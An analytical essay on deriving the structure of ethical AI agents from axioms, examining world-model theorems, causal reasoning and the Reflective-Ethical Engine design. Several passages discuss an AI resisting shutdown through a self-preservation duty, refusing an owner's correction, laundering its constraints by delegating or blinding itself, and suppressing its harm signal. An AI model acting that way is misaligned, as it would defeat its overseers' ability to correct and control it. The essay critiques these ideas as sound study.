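# Can the structures an ethical agent needs be derived from axioms instead of trained?

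## What does it mean to derive an ethical agent's structure instead of training its behaviour?

Developers usually get an artificial agent to behave well by training it. They put the system in many situations, score what it does, adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and hope the good behaviour carries over to situations they didn't sample. A much smaller group of researchers wants to start from axioms, a few premises about what an agent is, what it can know and who else shares its world. From these they try to derive capacities that any agent satisfying the axioms must have, including agents nobody has built yet. Designers could then build those capacities in instead of relying on training to produce them.

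Deriving an agent's structure is appealing because testing can miss faults in it. A developer can run only a finite number of tests, and the agent will eventually face a case unlike any of them. Suppose a hospital's prescription form has no box for allergies. Two patients with the same infection produce identical forms, but one is allergic to penicillin. Any rule for prescribing from the form alone gives both the same drug: either penicillin, which could kill the allergic patient, or a second-best antibiotic, which gives the other worse treatment than necessary. The hospital could treat ten thousand patients without allergies and see nothing wrong, but anyone who reads the blank form can quickly see what is missing. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this. If an agent's memory doesn't distinguish between two histories that call for opposite bets,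 each with high confidence, the agent must do badly on at least one of them.

Engineers can identify a missing capacity before it causes a failure. *Deriving Ethical Agency from Necessary Comparators* (2026), a design note for an agent called the Reflective-Ethical Engine, bases its argument on this. If a system fails because a known part is absent, engineers can diagnose the problem and perhaps repair it, but they have no specific fault to point to if it fails because its training differed from the world in some way nobody has described.

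However, a missing capacity in a trained network is harder to see than a missing box on a paper form. The network has no boxes to read, so its developers may be unable to tell whether a capacity is missing or stored somewhere they haven't looked.

### Capacities, components and what follows from what

A capacity is something an agent must be able to represent or compute, by whatever means, and a component is something that supplies it. For example, a driver must be able to tell where the road is. Eyes, a camera or lidar, which measures distances with a laser, can each supply that capacity, so proving that drivers need to locate the road doesn't prove that they need eyes.

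Derivations of ethical agency aim mostly at necessary conditions, which an agent must meet to be ethical but which don't guarantee that it is. Safe driving, for example, requires locating the road, but a drunk driver with good eyesight can do that and still drive dangerously. Making the list of necessary conditions longer doesn't by itself make it sufficient. A getaway driver may have the eyesight, the reflexes, the road sense and everything else an examiner looks for, and still run somebody down on purpose. A complete list of necessary conditions for ethical agency would likewise rule out some bad agents, but an agent that met them all could still be bad.

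### Agent, policy, regret and world model

Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes and what it is trying to achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by identifying the agent with its policy, the rule that takes the agent's goal and everything it has observed so far and returns the next action. The paper's example is a maintenance robot told to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Under a sensible policy, the robot fetches an engineer when the repair looks hard and attempts the repair itself when engineers are scarce.

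To say how good a policy is, they compare it with the best one possible. Regret is the shortfall. An agent satisfies a regret bound δ, a number between 0 and 1, if for every goal in some set

P(success with this policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best policy).

If the best possible robot would succeed in 80% of attempts, then a robot with δ = 0.25 succeeds in at least 60%. Regret is measured against the best achievable result rather than perfection, so a robot with an unfixable machine in an empty building fails every time but has zero regret. The goal also comes from outside the robot. If a robot is ordered to wreck the machine, low regret means that it is good at wrecking it.

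"World model" is a looser term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models of how an environment changes. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly to mean an estimate, for every state of the environment and every action, of how likely each next state is, with a limit on the error. In the robot example, that would include how likely the cover is to come off if the robot turns this bolt. Information scattered through the policy counts as a world model, even without a separate module, if someone could in principle calculate the estimates from it.

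### Three questions about one patient and one drug

A model that predicts can still lack what moral judgement seems to need, because "what will happen?" can mean several different questions. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) gives the example of a woman named Ann, who has a headache and some aspirin.

Suppose an onlooker sees only that Ann has taken a large dose of aspirin. He may be right to expect her headache to last longer than average, because people with bad headaches take more aspirin. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) works through a model in which headaches last longer at higher doses across the population, even though aspirin helps people at any given level of severity. The onlooker's prediction from observation is sound, but it is not a good reason to avoid aspirin.

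Now suppose Ann hasn't taken anything yet and wants to know whether aspirin would help. That is a question about an intervention. Dawid and colleagues imagine a large randomised trial in which headaches go away within half an hour for 30% of those who take aspirin and 12% of those who don't. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, she should take the aspirin.

Finally, suppose she took the aspirin and the headache went away. Whether it would have gone away anyway is a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened in this case had she acted otherwise. The trial can't settle it, since nobody can observe the same headache both treated and untreated. The bounds that Dawid and colleagues derive put the probability that the aspirin cured the headache between 60% (one minus 12/30) and 100%. More data of the same sort would not reduce this range to a single value.

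Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining. Each requires stronger assumptions or better data than the one before it, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) also stresses.

An agent that understood interventions perfectly but could not reason about counterfactuals, the top step, might be unable to tell a drug that only saves patients from one that also kills some. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) describes a made-up drug for pneumonia. In the records, 40% of patients recover whether they took it or not, because the drug only ever reaches people without pneumonia, for whom it does nothing. In a trial, 45% recover if everyone gets the drug and 40% if nobody does, which looks like a mild benefit. But in the equations behind the example, the drug saves 15 patients in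 every hundred and kills 10 who would otherwise have recovered. A different drug that saved five and killed nobody would produce the same trial results.

### Three kinds of necessity

A derivation concludes that an agent must have some structure. "Must" can mean at least three things here, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to an agent that lacks the structure.

Most people would refuse to call an agent ethical if it had no way of telling whether its own actions hurt anyone, however gently it behaved. The capacity is then necessary by definition, but withholding the label from an agent that lacks it doesn't change the agent. Someone with another idea of what "ethical" means can reject the definition, so arguments of this kind are only as strong as the agreement behind them. They can still be useful, because a good definition can help a designer see what she was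 trying to build.

A capacity is necessary for performance if no agent can reach a stated level of success at stated tasks without it. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent keeps its regret below a bound across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, a world model can be calculated from its policy. The lower the regret and the longer the goals, the more accurate the model. This holds however the agent was built or trained, and an agent without the information fails at tasks, whatever anybody calls it. But this kind of necessity depends on the tasks. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, even if it is optimal. Nayebi concludes more generally that tasks can force an agent to make only the distinctions they test. If no task rewards an agent for telling the harm it did from the harm that would have happened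 anyway, it doesn't need to learn the difference to perform well.

Necessity by commitment is the oddest of the three. A claim is necessary in this sense if nobody can act at all without being committed to accepting it. For example, a man running for the 8.15 train might insist that he has no reason to be on the platform by 8.15. He may believe what he says, but it is inconsistent with his running. More generally, anyone who pursues an end seems committed to there being some reason to take the steps it requires. Philosophers have hoped to derive even duties to other people in this way. Someone who rejects such a commitment is being inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't prevent them from acting.

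An argument becomes unreliable when it uses "must" in two of these senses. Suppose someone argues that an ethical agent must be able to work out how its actions affect others, that any competent agent must contain a world model, which provides this ability, and that competent agents will therefore have what ethics requires. The first "must" is about what we call "ethical", while the second is about what an agent needs to succeed at tasks. The argument shows only that competent agents have a capacity that ethical agents need, and a competent poisoner needs it too.

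An argument can also wrongly infer how a system will perform from a definition. The design note for the Reflective-Ethical Engine comes close to this when it predicts that scaling will not fix certain failures of current AI systems, on the ground that scaling does not add the missing parts. The prediction may be right, but it needs evidence about how such systems perform, which a definition of ethical agency does not provide. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is a reason for caution here, because it concerns a structure that sufficiently general agents acquire whether or not anyone installs it. The corresponding mistake in an argument from commitment is to infer "no agent will deny this" from "an agent that denies this contradicts itself". The inference fails because people contradict themselves every day.

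### Four tests for a derivation

A proof supports its conclusion about an agent only if its premises are true of that agent. Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, which the agent observes completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. That last condition is standard in the field, but it implies that any change can be undone, which is false of a world in which people die. Other researchers are already loosening some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds that the agent sees only in part and to agents whose choices involve chance. Where a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but someone has to check it by studying the agent itself.

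One should also ask which premise is normative, meaning that it already calls something good, valuable or required. If the conclusion tells an agent what it ought to do and the premises contain only facts, the derivation has a mistake in it, a point usually traced to David Hume. (Arguments from commitment try to avoid this problem by holding that the agent itself makes the value judgement when it acts.) Sometimes the normative premise is explicit, as in the Reflective-Ethical Engine, which introduces responsibility for others through an axiom about love. Often it is part of a definition that looks factual. Dawid and colleagues describe lawsuits in which public authorities claimed the health costs of smoking from tobacco companies. The companies could reply that smokers die younger, so smoking may save health services money. Courts have usually refused to consider this argument. They compare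 the actual world with one in which everybody lives exactly as long as they did, but in better health. That comparison rests on a decision about what the companies should answer for, since no fact about cigarettes determines it. A derivation that takes "the harm the agent caused" for granted may include a similar decision without examining it.

Each step in a derivation must also hold for every agent in the class, not only for one design. Control theorists showed long ago that an optimal controller can work from belief states, which are running estimates of whatever it cannot see directly. As Nayebi points out, this left open whether a controller could do without them, and settling that question took a different sort of proof. The same question arises whenever an argument moves from "the agent must compare these two things" to "the agent needs this part". We can test such a step by trying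 to imagine an agent, built some other way, that satisfies the premises but lacks the part. If there is one, the step has shown that a design would work, which is useful to an engineer but is not a derivation.

The easiest test to forget is whether the conclusion is an ethical property or only a capacity that ethics also uses. A quick way to check is to rerun the argument with a villain as the agent. If it works just as well, it hasn't yet established anything ethical, even if its vocabulary is warm. Nayebi proves that when the right choice depends on which condition an agent is in, the agent must keep track of that condition to succeed across shifting conditions. He likens the variables that do this to building blocks of emotion, but adds that the claim concerns functional organisation and carries no particular theory of emotion or experience. The caveat is needed because a card sharp who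 remembers whether the table is playing cautiously or wildly also has such a variable, and uses it to take the other players' money.

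## What does a full attempt look like, from axioms to components?

The Reflective-Ethical Engine (REE) goes all the way from premises about selfhood to named parts of a running program. Daniel Golden, a consultant psychiatrist, has developed it alone in his spare time since about 2021. He describes it in *What if harm avoidance were structural rather than learned?*, a post for LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning.

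The post carries an automated rejection notice because the forum rejects text written with a language model's help. Golden had disclosed that he has ADHD and wrote the post with help from Anthropic's model Claude, though the ideas and experimental design are his own. The notice has no bearing on whether he is right. He closes by asking readers which earlier work he has repeated and where the design fails.

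The formal argument is in an "unpublished Synthese paper", according to REE's home page (*Synthese* is a philosophy journal). The public material consists of design notes, code and numbered claims, and Golden raises or lowers his confidence in each claim as experimental results come in. In his guide to REE for other psychiatrists, he calls the evidence base "thin". His derivation is still worth following closely because he writes down premises that other people leave unstated, so a reader can find where the ethics enters the argument.

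### Eight axioms and two derivations

In REE's *Eight Foundational Axioms and Their Architectural Consequences* (2026), Golden arranges his premises so that each depends on the ones above it:

1. I think, so I exist.
2. Existence has enough value to justify continuing it.
3. I can't be certain of the universe beyond myself, but I must act on models of it.
4. I can change the world, and the world can destroy me.
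5. I have learned that others exist and are sufficiently like me.
6. Existence is bearable only if I am also responsible for the continued existence of others.
7. Love is how I carry out that responsibility: I model others as I model myself, and act to preserve them.
8. Language lets agents recognise that they are alike, and repair that recognition when it breaks down.

The overview of REE (2026) calls these commitments "articles of faith" that nobody can give up without thought becoming incoherent. That is plausible for the first, since a person has to exist to doubt that she exists. It is much less plausible for the second, since a person can conclude that life isn't worth continuing without contradicting herself.

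Golden then derives two responsibilities. The first is self-preservation. I exist, existence has value and the world can destroy me, so I am responsible for avoiding whatever would end my existence and seeking whatever sustains it. The second is model refinement. I am responsible for surviving in a world that can hurt me, and I have to act on models of it, so I am responsible for making those models as accurate as possible, especially about who is like me and what threatens me.

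Both derivations need more than the axioms provide. A museum visitor can stand next to a valuable, fragile vase without being responsible for its upkeep. To get from "this has value and could be lost" to "I must look after it", Golden needs another premise about who must look after valuable things. The gap is easy to miss when the valuable thing is one's own life, but it matters in a machine, which could take a duty to preserve itself as a reason to resist being switched off.

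Model refinement has a different problem. Accurate models usually help an agent survive, but not always. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about there being a predator, but it may well outlive a rabbit that waits to find out. Golden's fixed principles for REE similarly define cognition as staying viable rather than finding the truth, and they allow an agent to tolerate prediction errors when that keeps it viable. But if survival is the reason to be accurate, an agent that can survive without noticing other people's pain has been given no reason to notice it.

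### Where concern for others comes in

Golden argues from the self to other people by likeness. If others are selves like me, and existence has value, then their existence has value on the same grounds as mine. Whether this works depends on how one reads the second axiom. If it means that existence is valuable no matter whose it is, the conclusion follows, but the axiom already contained a good part of the ethics. If it means only that my existence is valuable to me, likeness shows only that yours is valuable to you, and a hired killer can accept that and continue to kill.

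Golden acknowledges this premise in his guide for psychiatrists, which calls the value of existence "the first normative commitment". He wrote it out as an axiom because the earlier version had "smuggled" value in through harm avoidance. Stating it explicitly is an improvement, but the value of existence is still assumed. He also lists as an open question whether vulnerability alone could generate value, in which case the second axiom would follow from the first and fourth. Leaving that question open is hard to reconcile with his statement that none of the eight axioms can be derived from the others.

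The sixth axiom is supposed to turn recognition into responsibility, and Golden bases his argument for it on mortality. If an agent must keep going, knows it will end and lives only for itself, he argues, all its projects will come to nothing. If it has looked after others, some of what it cared about will outlast it. He thinks love makes death bearable in this way, and an agent that recognises others but refuses responsibility for them is, in his words, "existentially broken".

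Many people would recognise their own lives in that, but it is a psychological claim with exceptions. Some people live contentedly alone, and some selfish people are untroubled. It is also unclear how the claim would apply to a machine. A robot whose owner backs up its memory every night may not face death in the relevant sense, and perhaps it finds nothing bearable or unbearable. Golden can restrict the axiom to agents for whom it is true, but then the derivation doesn't cover the others, which may include the machines we were worried about.

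Even where the sixth axiom is true, it supports less than Golden wants. A gangster who lives for his grandchildren has people who will outlast him, and his life may be bearable while he harms others. Golden answers that love spreads. If I model my sister accurately, I come to feel her love for other people, who love others in turn, until I love every mind sufficiently like mine. He labels this a conjecture and proposes to test it by building a system that works this way. Many people love a sister but can't stand the husband she loves, so in humans, at least, love often stops spreading at the first step.

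Golden registered five axioms in March 2026: uncertainty, self, world, others and love. On 7 April he expanded them to ten, then cut them to eight the same day by reclassifying self-preservation and model refinement as derivations. He regards the original five as a compressed version of the same foundation. That may be true of the first four, but the old fifth axiom was only that love exists and is more than self-interest. The new version adds that a life without responsibility for others is unbearable, which is a much stronger claim, and much more of the ethics depends on it.

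He derives ten objectives from the eight axioms together. An agent should preserve minds, preserve future options, reduce unnecessary suffering, increase shared joy, stay open to correction, seek the truth, stay able to love and be loved, maintain the shared world, keep future minds possible and communicate honestly. The argument for staying open to correction is that an agent nobody can correct has implicitly claimed a certainty it can't have. Uncertainty is a reason to listen to others, but it doesn't settle whom to obey.

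Golden leaves open which actions the axioms strictly forbid, which they strictly require, and what an agent should do when it can't preserve both itself and someone else. These gaps also limit his claim, in a note on how established ethical systems derive from REE (May 2026), that the axioms can ground the main concerns of thirty ethical approaches. These include duty ethics, on which some obligations hold whatever the outcome, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. The two give opposite advice about whether to break a promise when that would do slightly more good. Golden claims only that the axioms explain why both concerns matter, and that explanation might still not tell the agent whether to break the promise.

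The axioms extend concern to others based on likeness, so an agent that fails to see the likeness could exclude people, as has happened to disabled people and psychiatric patients. In the same note, Golden therefore tells the agent to lean towards inclusion wherever there is credible evidence of a mind. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the judgement that wrongly excluding someone is worse than wrongly including something, and that doesn't follow from the fact that agents make mistakes.

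### Six comparisons and the parts that make them

REE has four main parts besides its sensors, plus a control plane that sets how much to trust each signal. E1 is a slow model of the world that holds information over long periods. E2 is a fast model that predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a particular action. The hippocampal systems, which Golden named after a brain region involved in memory and navigation, propose sequences of actions. E3 chooses one of these sequences and commits the agent to it.

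In *Deriving Ethical Agency from Necessary Comparators*, Golden connects these parts to ethics through comparators. A comparator compares two quantities and passes on the difference so that the agent can learn from it. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature set on its dial, though it doesn't learn from the difference. It couldn't make this comparison if it stored only one number. Golden bases his argument on the same requirement, that an agent must represent two things separately to compare them. He lists six comparisons that an ethical agent needs to make.

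| Comparator | Distinction it needs | Component in REE | What Golden expects without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm versus the general state of the world | Two harm signals, one for present harm and one for accumulated harm | The agent can't detect harm, so it never learns to avoid it |
| Self-attribution | Self versus world | Separate representations of self and world; E2's predictions for different actions | The agent reacts to harm but can't take responsibility for it |
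| Harm against goal | Harm versus goal | A map in E3 that holds both | The agent never acts, or acts regardless of harm |
| Future consequences | Future versus present | E2's predictions and the hippocampal proposals | The agent misses harm that builds up slowly or arrives late |
| Commitment | Rehearsal versus action | A gate in E3 | The agent acts on every idea or on none |
| Other agents | One's own harm and goals versus someone else's | The self-model, reused for others in a future version | The agent has no basis for considering anyone else |

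Suppose a robot is running late delivering someone's dinner. It squeezes past a man, catches his walking stick and knocks him over. The robot's front wheel cracks and the man breaks his wrist.

The harm comparator registers the damage to the wheel. A camera alone might show only that the street now looks tilted, while a damage signal marks the change as bad for the robot. The fast signal responds to the crack at once, and the slow one adds it to the past month's wear. Neither responds to the wrist. The other five comparators work only on the agent's own harm and goals, so until the sixth is added, the robot registers the evening's events only as a small loss to itself.

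Self-attribution is about whether the robot brought the damage on itself. E2 predicts the result of what the robot did and the result of something else it could have done, and the comparator subtracts one from the other:

effect of the action = E2(state, action taken) − E2(state, alternative action)

Suppose E2 predicts 8 units of damage from squeezing past and 1 from stopping. The robot then attributes the difference, 7 units, to its own choice. If a loose paving slab would have cracked the wheel either way, both predictions are 8, so the robot attributes no damage to its choice.

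Golden calls this the minimal comparator for answering "would it have happened without me?", but it is closer to the question Ann asks before she takes the aspirin than to the one she asks after her headache has gone. If a mechanic later finds that the axle was already failing, the two predictions won't reflect that unless the robot's state already included it. The answer also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison, since stopping and swerving into the road give different results, and the axioms don't determine which to use.

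E3 then weighs the wheel against the dinner. Golden argues that an agent unable to do this would either never leave the depot or drive through anything in its way. But a robot could instead follow a fixed rule to deliver as quickly as it can without ever passing within a metre of a pedestrian. It would have delivered the dinner late and without knocking the man over, and it would not have had to weigh one outcome against another.

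The fourth comparator looks ahead. The cracked wheel may hold on flat ground and give way on the hill ten minutes later, and a robot that evaluated only the present would miss this. In REE, E2 looks 30 steps ahead and E1 looks 20. Golden considers looking ahead important because most morally significant harms take time to develop.

Before it squeezed past, the robot was only rehearsing the move. The commit gate should open only if the robot is confident enough to take an irreversible action, and in Golden's account an agent becomes responsible when the gate opens. The choice then leaves a lasting penalty, called moral residue, which makes similar choices less attractive in future. Residue builds up even when the choice was right, because an agent that shares a world with others can't avoid harming them altogether. This idea is appealing, and close to how decent people feel after an accident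 that wasn't their fault. It is harder to accept that commitment is the only source of responsibility, since we hold a lifeguard who nods off responsible for the swimmer even though he hasn't committed himself to anything.

The injury to the man's wrist doesn't count until the sixth comparator. Golden wants the robot to represent the man's harm and goals in the same form as its own, so that it can also run the other five comparisons for him, checking, for example, whether he was hurt, whether the robot did it, and whether the dinner was worth the injury. Golden doesn't think it would be enough to treat the man as an object with an injury score, because the comparators the robot uses for itself wouldn't apply to him.

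But the robot's experience of itself is a poor guide to people, because it can stand in the rain all night unharmed and have a damaged wheel replaced by morning. Similar representations are also not the only way to recognise harm to others. A vet knows what hurts a horse because she has studied horses, and an insurance investigator can work out who caused an injury from photographs and measurements.

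Representing both harms in the same form also leaves open how much the man's should count. The robot could treat an injury to his wrist as a thousandth as bad as damage to its wheel. A torturer may be very good at imagining what would hurt him in the other person's place, yet he counts that person's harm as a benefit. Golden needs the seventh axiom, about love, to give the man's harm its proper weight, and the part of REE that would apply it has to wait for a version with more than one agent. The first five comparators would also be useful to a mugger, who needs to know whether he is hurt, what he caused, whether the wallet is worth the risk, what will happen next and when to act.

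### Could a different design do the same work?

Golden concludes that REE is the minimal architecture for ethical agency: "No component is surplus." He argues that removing any part also removes a comparison. Without E2, for example, the agent loses self-attribution and its view of the future. This shows that each part is needed in this design, but it doesn't prove that every ethical agent needs the same parts.

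His own notes describe several ways to do the same job. REE's *E3 — Trajectory Selection and Commitment Engine* first has E3 add up weighted costs and pick the sequence of actions with the lowest total. It then describes a different rule that rejects any sequence that seriously fails on harm, identity or resources and accepts one that makes reasonable progress towards the goal. The two rules can disagree, because the first might allow a serious harm in return for a large enough gain and the second would not. If both satisfy the requirement to weigh harm against goals, the requirement doesn't determine which one to use.

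The commit gate has changed too. In the derivation it is a threshold on confidence. In the note on E3, a plan must also be feasible, ethically admissible and compatible with signals about the agent's general condition, and there are three gates, for movement, current task and motivation. According to the home page, an April 2026 version without commitment machinery still moved around stably and avoided harm, although it kept a simpler go/no-go choice.

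The job of looking ahead has moved from one component to another. In a progress report on the first version of REE, Golden writes that he hadn't cleanly separated E2 from the hippocampal systems, and that the hippocampal systems should generate sequences of actions while E2 checks whether they are feasible. The later derivation still lists multi-step prediction under E2. Moving a job between parts is reasonable engineering, but it shows that the need to foresee consequences didn't determine which part should foresee them.

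The two harm signals are the clearest example. Golden's derivation presents them as a consequence of imperfect signals, because one signal can't separately represent present harm and accumulated harm. But according to REE's *SD-011*, he split the signal after two experiments had failed to predict harm from the agent's representation of the world. REE's *MECH-219* also describes three levels: fast pain, a medium-term sense of unpleasantness, and slow suffering that depends on whether the agent can control what is happening. All three may be useful, but it is hard to see how two were the minimum the axioms allowed if the design then needed a third.

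Imperfect signals are also a problematic starting point. Golden holds that an agent with perfect signals could read the truth directly from them and would need no hierarchy of comparators. Noise explains why an agent should trust some signals more than others, but it doesn't explain self-attribution, because a perfect recording of the street would show the man falling but not whether he would have fallen had the robot stopped. The robot also couldn't learn from perfect sensors how many minutes of delay to accept to protect someone's wrist.

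The design was also recorded before the axioms. A snapshot of REE (2026) from 17 February already includes E1, E2, E3, the hippocampal systems and the control plane. Golden registered the first axioms a month later and the derivation from comparators on 12 April. He may have had the axioms in mind for years before he wrote them down, but given this order, we should check whether the premises that supposedly force the design would have led somebody else to it.

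Golden offers REE's resemblance to the brain as independent support for his derivation, but he drew on neuroscience when designing REE, so some resemblance is to be expected. He matches its components to most major brain structures, such as the harm comparator to the amygdala and the commit gate to the basal ganglia. According to the derivation note, he didn't build the design to fit the biology, and the match is strong evidence that the derivation is correct. But he tells LessWrong readers that REE "draws substantially on neuroscience", and he tells psychiatrists that the brain mappings are "design inspirations". In REE's *ARC-033*, he supports one of the predictive models by pointing out that sensory areas of the brain cancel expected pain signals, while an area involved in the unpleasantness of pain does not.

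The influence ran both ways, though. Golden recalls that he found one harm signal inadequate in early tests, and only then saw a reason for the two pain pathways he had learned about in college, a fast one that locates an injury and a slow one that makes it urgent. If he remembers correctly, this is modest evidence that two signals are a good solution, but it can't show that no other solution works.

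### What Golden can say in reply

His best reply is still that engineers can diagnose such a system's failures, which doesn't require the design to be minimal or even to follow from the axioms. He predicts that failures will cluster at the boundaries where a comparator is missing, rather than occur at random. As a psychiatrist, he describes them in psychiatric terms. An agent that trusts its existing beliefs too much might resist correction like a person with a delusion, and one whose moral residue grows faster than it can process it might become unable to act, like someone overwhelmed by guilt. He stresses that these are hypotheses about a simulated system, not diagnoses.

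An engineer can want separate components because they make faults easier to find, without accepting any axiom about love. But they only help with diagnosis if their labels are accurate. Much of what happens inside REE's components is learned, so a component called "harm" could learn to track something else.

Golden also argues that REE has no route from perception to action that bypasses harm evaluation, a property he can't find in systems whose good behaviour comes from training. An inspector could check this by looking at how the components are connected. He therefore expects safety to improve with capability, because a better model of the world should produce a better harm signal. He doesn't guarantee this. The most serious exception, which he calls an open problem, is that the agent could learn to suppress its harm signal instead of avoiding harm, much as an addict chases a feeling. Even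 if that were solved, the benefit to other people would depend on whose harm the signal tracks.

Finally, he doesn't claim that structure is enough. The overview adds that a developing agent needs caregiving, meaning the experience of being loved and treated as lovable, before its capacity for ethics will motivate it. This makes the project more believable, since children need the same thing, but it is also a large concession. If two copies of REE could turn out differently because one had a better upbringing, developers would still have to get the upbringing right and test whether it had worked, which they had hoped to rely on less.

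### Other axioms, other ethics

Another independent writer starts from five axioms and reaches a rather different morality in 568 steps. The axioms are that something exists, that each thing is what it is, that there is consciousness, that contradictions are impossible and that things act according to their nature. The writer considers each one undeniable because anyone who denies it has to rely on it. For instance, a denial that anything exists is itself something that exists.

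The argument continues from a conscious being in a world of causes to a being that must choose between what sustains it and what doesn't. Such a being needs reason and liberty, and its choices have stakes only because it can cease to exist. The writer defines value as whatever sustains the being's functional identity, and derives requirements including rationality, productiveness, independence, justice, property and truthfulness. The requirements don't include Golden's love and shared joy.

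The definition of value introduces the ethics. Someone can accept that things exist and have causes without accepting that what is good for her is whatever keeps her alive. A parent who runs into a burning house doesn't seem to use that standard. Some of the later requirements look doubtful even for an agent that wants to persist. Monks, for example, have lived long lives on goods they didn't own, in communities that lasted for centuries. The writer invites criticism and identifies the step to volition, where the being faces its basic choice, as the most vulnerable one outside the axioms.

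The two systems conflict on whether a conscious robot should accept correction from outside. Suppose the robot's owner wants to overwrite its rule about passing pedestrians. In Golden's system, the robot should stay open to correction because it can never be sure it is right. In the five-axiom system, the problem doesn't arise for today's machines, which are treated as tools. But a conscious machine must correct itself from within, and it can be conscious only if nobody can install conclusions in it from outside, which rules out the owner's change.

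Axionic Agency takes a third approach, describing choices that an agent can't coherently endorse instead of listing values. *Structural Alignment II — Notes* summarises a December 2025 paper on this approach by David McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2, OpenAI's language model. McFadzean thinks that teaching a system good values won't suffice, because it can keep the values and still find a way around them, which he calls laundering. A delivery robot that may not squeeze past pedestrians could send another robot to do it, switch off its camera so as not to see them, or point out that a pedestrian had accepted the delivery company's terms and conditions.

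Six constraints are meant to rule out such routes. An agent's commitments must actually bind it, and they must bind any successor it creates. It must use its best available understanding of the facts, and this requirement is stricter when the stakes are high. It may not endorse a serious, avoidable loss of another agent's options without consent. Consent obtained by coercion or deception doesn't count. It may not deny that others are agents when its own agency depends on recognising them. On this view, a system that breaks these rules is incoherent as an agent, so this is an argument from commitment.

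The difficulty is what "incoherent" means. The notes begin with a warning that a system can deceive, defect and blind itself while remaining internally consistent. Calling such a system incoherent therefore requires a further standard, which the paper supplies by defining a class of "Reflective Sovereign Agents" that satisfy the six constraints. A liar doesn't belong to this class but can still make plans and carry them out. Builders could choose this standard for their machines and try to meet it, but the liar would have no reason to adopt it.

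The constraints also allow terrible aims. The agent is bound to those who authorised it, and McFadzean and his co-author accept in the notes that if the source of its authority is destructive, the system will be "faithfully destructive". They regard this as a proper division of labour, in which alignment makes systems faithful and governance decides who may authorise them. The rule about other agents' options gives outsiders some protection, provided they count as agents. The man outside the chemist's may not count, because the robot can't coherently deny the standing of the people who authorised it, but that argument doesn't cover people who didn't.

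This disagreement undermines the claim that a set of axioms must be right because it feels impossible to deny. Golden and the five-axiom writer both feel that way about their foundations, yet they would give a conscious robot incompatible instructions about its owner. Ethics might still be derivable, though. If two people add up the same bill and get different totals, at least one of them is wrong, but the bill still has a total. Some of the differences may also not be conflicts, since an agent could be both loving and productive.

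All three approaches assume an agent that can affect a world and can get things wrong, but they differ on value. Golden assigns value to existence and makes the agent responsible for others, the five-axiom writer ties it to whatever sustains the agent, and Axionic Agency leaves the aims to whoever holds authority. Swapping one of these for another would change whom the robot serves and whom it avoids harming, but the robot would still need to find the pavement, predict what its wheels will do and notice when it has hit something.

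## What must any competent agent contain, whatever its values?

A delivery robot has to predict how its wheels will move, whether it works for a charity or a smuggler. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that any agent good enough at its job must contain some kind of model of the world. Their results about what good performance requires are the most rigorous available for deriving an agent's structure, and they need no premise about what an agent ought to do.

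### Regulators, controllers and forecasters

The best-known early result comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows much less than the title claims. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimises entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, they prove that such a regulator has a deterministic policy, so it always does the same thing in the same situation. They count this policy as the model because it assigns an action to each state of the system.

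By Conant and Ashby's standard, a policy can count as a model even if it assigns the same action to every state. Suppose a greenhouse stays at 20 degrees as long as the gardener opens the vent every morning, whatever the weather. A gardener who always opens the vent is a perfect regulator, so her habit counts as a model of the weather, even though nobody could tell from it whether it was raining.

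Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's internal model principle (1976) requires more structure in an agent, but only in linear control systems, where responses are proportional to inputs. Suppose a car's cruise control has to hold exactly 60 miles an hour up a steady hill, even if the car is slightly heavier than its designers expected. It must be able to keep the throttle open after the speed error has fallen to zero. A part that adds up past errors and holds the total can do this, producing a constant push to match the hill's constant pull. More generally, the controller must be able to generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance it cancels, so it must contain an internal model, though only of the disturbance.

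*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that a causal model can be recovered from the behavior of an agent that adapts optimally when its surroundings change. Suppose a program forecasts whether a road will flood from the rainfall and the level of a river. Somebody might dam the river, or the rainfall might double. If the program makes the best possible forecast after every such change, an outsider can work out from its forecasts which variables cause which, and how strongly. The outsider does this by mixing different changes in varying proportions and finding the mixture at which the forecast switches. If the forecasts fall slightly short of the best possible, a shortfall called regret, the outsider can still recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, though weak causal links may be missing. The exceptions require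 a finely tuned environment, such as one where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary without changing their average.

The 2024 theorem applies only if the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. A flood forecaster meets this condition because the river rises regardless of the forecast, but a robot squeezing past a pedestrian does not. Harm usually involves changing the world, so a derivation of ethical agency needs a theorem that covers agents whose decisions affect their environment.

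### Betting on a bolt

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers such agents. It assumes a finite, fully visible world in which any change can be undone, at least two possible actions, and a deterministic policy. Goals are stated using "now", "next" and "eventually", and the agent may have to achieve several goals in order. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest such sequence. The agent must satisfy the regret bound δ on every goal up to a given depth, including goals it can achieve in either of two ways.

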